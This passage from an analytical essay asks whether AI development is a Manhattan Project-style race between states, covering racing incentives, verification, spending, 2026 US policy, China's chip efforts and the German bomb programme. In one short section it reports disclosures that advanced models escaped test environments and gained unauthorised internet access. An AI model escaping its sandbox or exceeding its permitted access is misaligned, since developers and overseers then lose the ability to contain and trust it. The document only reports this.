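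Leaders may also fear losing the race more than causing a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The model is simple and not based on data, but it suggests that inspections could do harm if they failed to stop a race. Stopping becomes safer for a team if inspections show that its rival has stopped, but may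 become riskier if they show that the rival is a month behind and still working.

### Whether anyone could verify restraint

Advocates of racing mainly answer that no country could be sure its rival had stopped. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would collapse because a secret crash programme could bring dominance within months. Some of his opponents partly agree. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium that nobody can verify, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and prevent violations. They think mutual threats of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections.

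Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other intelligence methods could find. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add checks. They think the bigger obstacle is a lack of political will.

Katzke and Futerman draw on two studies of arms control. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that agreements often fail because inspections strict enough to prove compliance also expose a country's military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that dual-use technologies are easiest to control when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology has not spread through the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would look different from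 ordinary AI development and nobody would yet depend on it.

It is doubtful that a project to build superintelligence would look different from commercial AI work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, and these companies also sell AI to the public. An inspector could confirm that a data centre exists without knowing whether the company is using it to serve customers or to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Governments may therefore have only a limited time to make an agreement they can check, while building superintelligence still requires large data centres.

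Rendall and colleagues also propose that countries share what they learn about making AI safe, a step that requires no verification. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent fits best where a safety method, like those devices, does not make the rival's technology more powerful.

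## The case that AI is the wrong kind of technology for the comparison

Other critics object to the Manhattan Project comparison itself because they think AI is the wrong kind of technology for it. The political scientist Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

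Critics often present their reasons together, but the reasons support different conclusions. A reason to doubt that AI will make one country dominant may not cast doubt on whether countries are competing over it.

### One device and one test

The Manhattan Project's task was hard but well defined. It had to make enough fissile material and find a way to detonate it. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) contrasts this with AGI, for which nobody has a comparable list of problems to solve. AGI also has no equivalent of the Trinity test, because researchers who study animal minds still disagree about what general intelligence is and how to test for it.

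Martin and Halina also argue that the hard scientific work was over before the Manhattan Project began. They say the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, which makes a crash programme in AI a riskier investment. This argument has weakened with time. Chessen and Martell (2025) note in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that AI development now follows scaling laws, meaning that models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute and data. Developers have therefore made progress by spending more, without a theory of intelligence, though nobody can be sure that this will continue.

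A 2025 article in The National Interest attributes the bomb to decades of government-funded basic science and to openness among allies, especially Britain, rather than to three years' work. A government that accepted this account would spend more on open research and less on a secret laboratory.

Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, objects that AI has no "finish line", no point after which a nation has won. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports her essay. Her objection is a problem for the congressional commission that recommended a race to AGI, because Congress would be funding a programme and might never be able to tell when it had finished. It is a weaker objection to the claim that states are racing, because a race can continue without a finish line. Harding expects leaders who cannot see the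 finish line to make it a rule never to slow down or help anyone else speed up.

A related argument concerns the value of being first. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so a state's position depends mainly on whether it has one. The value of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity depends on how good they are. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz co-wrote in 2025, puts AI in this second group. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, improves for decades and has uses across most of the economy.

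If that is right, reaching a milestone first matters less than having good systems year after year, and it seems doubtful that the first to arrive gains decisive power. But the AI Frontiers article makes an exception for superintelligence, which it considers ambiguous and unproven but which might give its creator a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner's case is about superintelligence, so the argument weakens it much less than it weakens the case for a Manhattan Project for AI in general.

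### Apollo and other models

Some critics still want a large national programme, but modelled on Apollo, which was public and run by civilians, rather than on the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings victory merely by existing. Their programme would fund AI education, help for small businesses, electricity generation, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. They rely partly on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that national power depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide and effective use.

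Chessen and Martell fear that a secret military project would make the public lose trust in AI. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and the fear of radiation slowed its adoption dramatically. They also warn that China would have the advantage in a contest to build data centres and power stations. They cite Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and say that China adds five times as much power generation each year as the United States.

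These are good arguments against secrecy and military control, but not against racing. Apollo was a race with a named rival, and its finish line was at least as clear as the Trinity test. Chessen and Martell still want the United States to dominate AI. They expect a peaceful, scientific framing to make conflict with China less likely, but Chinese officials would presumably look at the aim as well as the framing. China's strength in construction would also help it compete with a public programme as much as with a secret one. Harding favours the space race as a model too, but for its diplomacy, which she thinks turned a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules.

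The Chinese critic Li Yan argues against concentrating resources at all. Li directs a technology and cybersecurity institute within the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research body in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded by aiming at a "single-point breakthrough" in physics and engineering, whereas AI depends on continual changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and is valuable because so many parts of society can use it. Li thinks building a central government platform would mean underestimating how widely innovation is spread, and calls the Manhattan label "little more than a political rallying point".

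Li also names practical obstacles to the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme. The Trump administration has cut research funding, the American power grid is ageing, and agencies, universities and companies may not want to share their data. The programme would face these problems whether or not it was compared to the Manhattan Project. Li's broader claim, that no country can monopolise technology any more, is convenient for a Chinese institute because it suggests that American limits on chip exports are futile. Li still sees a rivalry, and describes AI competition as a "protracted war" across everything from hardware to industry, which is a reason for steady investment rather than a sprint.

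Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison, though they admit it "lacks a certain flair". The grid grew piecemeal out of private business, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

### Private companies and public release

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it to the public. Gibbons quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* article that argues nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful and adaptable capability. A released model would also cause harm differently, through many users misusing it over time.

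Gibbons nevertheless finds the comparison useful for drawing attention to how much depends on one person in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

The first claim in the Manhattan comparison is that states lead the work. Companies' control of AI counts against this claim as a description, but it does not show that states should stay out. Aschenbrenner also starts from companies' control of AI, and he concludes that no start-up can handle superintelligence. But a government that agreed with him would find it harder to take over the work than it was in 1942. Martin and Halina point out that many of the best physicists had fled Europe for the United States in the 1930s, and that the war allowed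 the government to enlist nearly everyone it needed. AI experts work for competing companies, and many would resist moving to a remote laboratory under military secrecy.

Private development also leaves open how much a leader gains. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes two possibilities without choosing between them. If armed forces can easily adapt commercial AI, military uses will spread quickly and the first to develop them will gain little. If adapting it is harder than people expect, existing powers such as the United States and China will gain more, and countries that fail to adapt will lose more.

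The economic historian Adam Tooze takes the point about private companies furthest. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) quotes his own *Financial Times* column, which argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy. The bomb's makers wrestled with their consciences, he writes, while "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

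If Tooze is right about the money, there is reason to doubt that governments would agree to a pause, as well as reason to doubt the Manhattan comparison. Katzke and Futerman's model treats each country as a single player that can stop if it expects its rival to stop. But stopping would badly hurt a country whose economy leaned heavily on AI investment, even if it had no rival.

Tooze also complains that historical analogies console people. When people are uncertain, they turn to history for a story with a reassuring end, so they speak of the Manhattan Project more than of Hiroshima. This criticism seems fair to politicians who use the phrase as a promise of success, but less fair to Aschenbrenner, who uses the comparison to warn of war and permanent dictatorship.

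### Scarce materials and copied models

Fissile material is scarce, so governments can control who gets it. The AI Frontiers article argues that AI has no equivalent. Compute comes closest, because one company in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, better algorithms can improve performance without more chips, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up. A trained model is also software, which its owner can copy and often wants to sell widely.

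The *Foreign Affairs* article draws the same contrast, according to Digi24's Romanian news report *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* ("Luck can run out"). Nuclear materials are much easier for inspectors to track and count than the components of an AI system, and people can copy, transfer and adapt models.

AI is easier to copy than the atomic bomb was, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Soviet spies stole atomic secrets too, and a stolen AI model is of little use without chips to run it. Both technologies combine ideas that can leak with equipment that is harder to obtain, though AI depends more on the ideas. Copying therefore undermines any plan that relies on a long monopoly. A crash programme is not necessarily pointless, however, because advocates can argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that the laboratories need better security.

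Copying also makes it harder to control AI the way governments control nuclear weapons. The AI Frontiers article mainly argues against proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it recommends standards like those for civil aviation instead. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that AI requires the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, but anyone who agrees with him has to explain what inspectors would count.

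The *Foreign Affairs* article adds that AI has had no Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that advanced models escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The disclosures alarmed Washington, but Digi24 reports the article's view that the incidents have caused no large-scale damage and are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure. Governments would have to win support for controls while much of the danger is still abstract. Like the problem of copying, this makes a treaty harder to reach but does little to weaken the argument for racing.

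### Weapon races inside a general-purpose technology

Many researchers agree with the critics' main point. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. She also found agreement that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

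Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry and can help people recognise policies that will fail. Her review includes a study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord. He concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, so rival teams would stay close behind and leave little time for safety work at the end. His conclusion is evidence, drawn from the same history Aschenbrenner invokes, against Aschenbrenner's plan to use a long lead to make AI safe. The review's favourable view of the analogy should be treated with some caution, because Hatz selected works that draw on nuclear history for advice, and people who think the comparison worthless are less likely to have written one.

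Supporters of a race can accept that AI resembles electricity and still look for an application of it comparable to the bomb. The combustion engine was also a general-purpose technology, and armies competed to build better tanks and aircraft with it. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, predicts "many AI arms races" as countries develop new algorithms, rather than a single, exclusively military race.

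A general-purpose technology can have a sharp threshold. Fully autonomous AI research, where Hendrycks and Khoja would draw their red line, might be one if it led to an intelligence explosion. So the critics cannot rule out a decisive AI capability just by pointing to AI's many ordinary uses.

But an advocate who gives this reply has to name the capability that would be decisive and say how anyone would know that a country had reached it. The congressional commission did neither when it defined AGI. A programme to find and repair flaws in critical software before a rival could exploit them would have a much clearer problem and a better test of success. It would resemble the original Manhattan Project more closely than a race to AGI does, though it would promise far less power.

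### Who benefits from the story of a race

Another line of criticism concerns the effects of calling AI a race, whether or not it is one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They also wrote that the language reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced ambitions.

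Ó hÉigeartaigh has since co-written a study of how technology companies used the story in Washington. One of his co-authors describes the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data and warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. But later in 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

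The Transformer article shows people using the same story to argue for conflicting policies. Companies have used it to oppose regulation and to seek military contracts. Officials under President Biden used it to justify restrictions on chip exports to China, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, used it to argue for tighter ones. Because the story can support lighter regulation as easily as tighter export controls, it gives Congress little guidance on which to choose. It does help proposals win support. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

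None of this shows that the story is false. Transformer concedes that some advocates sincerely believe it, and a company can profit from a true warning. The timing of speeches and contracts does not show that one led to the other. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which financed some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy. The lobbying record is mainly useful as a reason to ask for evidence when someone with a contract at stake describes China's plans.

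The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that race logic makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic, as blocking the Manhattan Project would have. Harding goes further and calls the race story a self-fulfilling prophecy. If American leaders act on it, Chinese leaders have more reason to do the same, and each government can then point to the other's response as proof of a race. This is plausible, but a self-fulfilling prophecy eventually comes true, so critics cannot use evidence that people exaggerated the race in 2018 or 2024 to show that no race exists in 2026.

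## Whether AI development is a race between states

Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up of weapons by two states or alliances, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. By that definition the Manhattan Project was not part of an arms race, because the United States and Germany were already at war. Colin Gray's *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971) describes parties that see each other as adversaries, improve their forces quickly, and plan them according to what the other side has done and may do next. But two countries can both spend heavily on AI because it is useful, as many once built railways, without reacting to each other.

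In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain that a subject such as technology becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules of politics. An energy secretary who calls AI "Manhattan Project 2" is attempting this, but succeeds only if Congress and the public then tolerate emergency measures.

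These definitions help to describe a national-security race, a contest in which states treat reaching a technology before a named rival as a matter of security and act on each other's progress. They suggest five tests for AI:

- **A named rival.** Each side responds to the other's progress.
- **A military payoff.** Leaders expect a large one.
- **State direction.** Governments decide what gets built and how fast.
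- **A threshold.** People could recognise the goal when someone reached it.
- **Exceptional measures.** Governments resort to secrecy, compulsion or other steps outside ordinary politics.

Huntington's and Gray's definitions of an arms race don't require a threshold for the states to reach, since two navies can go on outbuilding each other for decades. But the Manhattan Project comparison fits only if AI development has one, because a crash programme aims at a single goal.

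### Whether money could buy AGI sooner

A crash programme also makes sense only if spending more gets a country there sooner. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call the period when this is true a "runway". It begins once scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and the remaining problems are clear enough to hand to engineers. Whether extra spending helps depends on how easily people can split the work into parts and do them in parallel, which they call the problem's "surface area". They argue that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 the problem had separate parts, such as isotope separation, that engineers could work on.

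Governments can misjudge what AGI would involve. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year pursuing what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI, with only a very primitive idea of it.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached the runway. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for building AGI, and no government seemed to have started a giant project. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could have afforded it. Levin and Maas estimated that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively more than private companies could afford.

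Private companies now spend far more than that. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the first three months of 2026 (Klein 2026, *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*). By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this spending suggests that well-informed people think more money will buy much better AI. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a data centre can pay for itself by running products far less capable than AGI.

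Levin and Maas were most worried about the moment when governments noticed a runway, meaning that enough money could get them to AGI quickly. Until then, a government gives up little by cooperating with others. Once it believes there is a runway, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and international agreements on AI could suddenly become unstable.

### Spending on the bomb and on AI

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates what a national project could achieve. It assumes that the American government starts the project, pools private companies' AI resources, and invests a share of gross domestic product (GDP) similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's at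 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Their Apollo share is twice the one Levin and Maas give, apparently because it covers everything NASA spent.

The calculation assumes that the project spends the larger sum every year for three years. It spends a fifth of the money on things other than hardware, and each year's chips deliver 30 per cent more computing per dollar than the previous year's. The project then trains one model on all its chips for 100 days. Berg and Ho assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, in a less precise number format that makes them twice as fast. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second method, based on the chip company Nvidia's sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹.

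Berg and Ho estimate that a government AI project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho think the government could secure the power by giving its own orders priority.

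Berg and Ho also found that $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware, so a national project would mostly concentrate existing spending. Even without extra electricity, pooling the companies' chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips, and that huge training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time whatever the budget.

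Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates what companies actually invested. The table compares her figures for the first quarter of 2026 with the earlier peaks and with Klein's total for the five cloud companies.

| Spending | What it covers | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | One government programme | 0.4% |
| NASA, Apollo peak | The whole agency | 0.8% |
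| AI infrastructure, early 2026 | Data centres, hardware and networking in the United States | About 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure, early 2026 | The same, including uses other than AI | About 1.5% |
| Five cloud companies, early 2026 | All their capital spending, including projects abroad | About 2% |

The 0.8 per cent figure for AI is approximate. Epoch AI counts all spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending, which would overstate the figure if spending on other business computing also grew faster than before.

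Even so, American companies are investing about twice as large a share of the economy in AI infrastructure as the government spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. They are competing with one another, and much of what they build serves paying customers. Their spending matches that of the project Berg and Ho imagine, but the government does not control the work and the companies have not pooled their resources.

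### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The closest thing to an American national project is the Genesis Mission of November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". The mission does not depend on reaching AGI. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

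About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. If the agencies spent $5 billion in a single year, that would be about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending in today's terms.

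Congress has been reluctant to spend more on the Genesis Mission. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft in November 2026 capped funding for mission-related work at about $468 million, while the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting a "decade-long endeavor". He has also had to rebut reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Unlike Roosevelt's officials, who hid the bomb's budget from Congress, Gil is publicly asking Congress for more money.

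The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a panel of officials, though it sounds more like a crash programme. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of keeping the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

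Clayton's panel has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. Under its charter, it must recommend improvements the government can make with its existing powers (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). It will not work as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton*). By mid-October it had started work by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November the Justice Department announced a related task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. The law firm Bracewell thinks the task force's impact remains to be seen (*The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

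The force takes its name from a 29 September order in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. He also asked for a federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. If the term already covers today's AI, it no longer names a future goal that anyone could race towards.

On the same day, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end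 of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover the supervision of models and leave the companies to decide what to build and how fast.

### Compulsion against Anthropic

The US government has been much more forceful with one company, Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon used in classified work. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic did not want its models used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

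On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could do no business with it. The courts have since split, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In August a federal judge permanently blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations and the contractor ban, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

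On 12 June, the Commerce Department separately ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers until the department lifted the controls 18 days later. According to Swift (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that the order was based on national security concerns and was a step towards common standards for reviewing advanced models.

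These exceptional measures did not get AI built any faster. The Pentagon cut itself off from a leading developer, and the export order took two of the most advanced American models out of use for more than two weeks. The export order does fit the narrower aim of keeping powerful AI out of foreign hands. There has been some secrecy too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc".

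The government has little financial leverage over these companies because the Pentagon is a small customer for AI, whereas the Army was the only customer for an atomic bomb. The government's 2025 defence contracts with Anthropic and three other developers were worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, by the company's own account in Harris and Cho.

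### What China is trying to do

China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, but this does not show whether its leaders are trying to reach AGI before the United States. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, although they were building up every part of the AI industry, from chips to applications.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing to make models that need less compute, to attract users around the world, and to build AI into cars, phones and robots. Beijing encourages this through its "AI Plus" initiative, which supports using AI in research, factories, schools and health care, and its latest five-year plan targets robotics and other "embodied AI". A few executives do talk about AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive,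 Eddie Wu.

Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of whether China is racing to AGI than its slogans are. When the United States relaxed export controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to help Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to get it would dominate the rest, would probably buy every chip it could. Most of China's leading models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, which would be strange if Beijing saw them as weapons.

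The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research institute in Washington, argues that China is pursuing frontier AI research as well as applications. Chinese local governments have run AGI programmes since 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had an official classification of AGI subfields. Xi Jinping, the country's leader, had urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The foundation says that wide use of AI and frontier research support each other, and that the research could lead to an AGI under China's own control.

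The foundation is right that a country can pursue both factory robots and AGI, so China's enthusiasm for robots does not prove that it is indifferent to AGI. But Xi was talking about AI in general, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The local programmes show interest in AGI, but not that Beijing has a deadline or thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive. The restrictions on chip imports suggest that Beijing expects a long contest and cares more about not depending on American suppliers.

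China's state funding also goes largely to the industry's foundations. The congressional commission counted $150 billion or more for semiconductors since 2014, about what the five American cloud companies spend on capital projects in three months. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. China's computing sites can still be small by American standards. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. American export controls account for some of that difference, so it does not prove that China lacks ambition.

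China has one project that closely resembles the Manhattan Project. In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. The project, which Reuters's sources called China's Manhattan Project, included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

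The Manhattan Project label fits China's effort to build a chipmaking machine well. The state directs the work in secret, American export controls gave it a purpose, and its success will be clear once the machine makes usable chips. The project resembles Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, more than Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, because it would produce the scarce material that the rest of the work needs. But better chips would help China with phones and missiles as well as AI, so the project is weak evidence of a race to AGI.

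### Which tests AI passes

The table applies the five tests and Levin and Maas's condition to the two wartime and post-war bomb programmes and to AI in late 2026.

| Test | United States, 1942 | Soviet Union, 1945 | United States, late 2026 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named rival, with each side responding | Half: feared Germany but knew little of its work | Yes: followed the American project through spies | Yes: China | Partly: responds mainly to American chip controls |
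| Large military payoff expected | Yes | Yes | Yes, among other benefits | Yes, among other benefits |
| State direction | Yes | Yes | No: companies lead | Partly: the state steers companies |
| Recognisable threshold | Yes: a working bomb | Yes: a working bomb | No | No, except for the chip machine |
| Exceptional measures | Yes: secrecy and hidden budgets | Yes: secrecy and prison labour | Some, mostly to restrict AI | Few for models; secrecy for the chip machine |
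| Money can buy speed | Yes, though with large technical risks | Yes: the American bombs had proved it possible | Yes for better models; unknown for AGI | The same, but short of chips |

The United States and China each have a named rival in AI and expect a military payoff from it, though the evidence is clearer for the United States. Neither country has a defined threshold to reach first, and the US government does not direct the work. Washington's exceptional measures show that officials treat advanced AI as a security matter, but a government trying to arrive first would have used them to speed up development. In late 2026, the two states are security rivals in AI and are racing over chips, while the race to build the most capable models is mainly between companies.

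AI development could become a race between states faster than the bomb programmes got under way. The American government would not have to build an equivalent of Oak Ridge, because companies have already paid for the data centres. It would have to take control of their chips and put them to one purpose, and the Defense Production Act might give it some of the power to do so. Levin and Maas also point out that a government could sprint for AGI by secretly backing companies, with the work spread over many sites, so the absence of a central site like Los Alamos does not rule out such a sprint.

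A country can also start racing when no rival is. Fear of a German bomb was enough to start the Manhattan Project, and a belief that China was close to AGI could lead the United States to start a similar project, whether or not the belief was true.

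## Germany and Japan: rivals who were not close to a bomb

Germany, the rival that American scientists set out to beat, decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb. The Americans did not learn this for more than two years. Japan had two small bomb programmes, and neither enriched any uranium.

### What the Allies feared and what Germany did

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany. Over the next two years, Germany's conquests gave it laboratories and raw materials across Europe. In *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs*, a review of a book by the historian Vince Houghton, McDonnell (2020) writes that the thought of German superiority drove many American scientists "almost to panic".

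German research started early. The army set up a nuclear section in June 1939, and that August a national newspaper described how uranium might erupt like an artificial volcano. But no Nazi leader showed much interest in a bomb until June 1942, when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, discussed one with the physicists. They thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and would use raw materials and workers that the arms factories needed. Heisenberg also could not rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere, though the delay and the shortages were probably reason enough to reject the project. Research continued on a small scale. The last German reactor experiment, in early 1945, did not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction.

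The German forecast was good. The Manhattan Project had far more money than the German project and was not being bombed, yet it took just under three years from the Army's takeover to the Trinity test, which came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The historian Mark Walker concluded that the German scientists did their best to make a weapon, but that a new wonder weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning.

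The Americans knew none of this. In the summer of 1942, worried scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush to set up an intelligence programme, but it achieved little until Leslie Groves took it over in September 1943. The Allies acted on their fears. American scientists drew up a plan to kidnap Heisenberg. Between October 1942 and February 1944, commandos targeted a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for reactors, three times, and 140 American bombers also attacked it.

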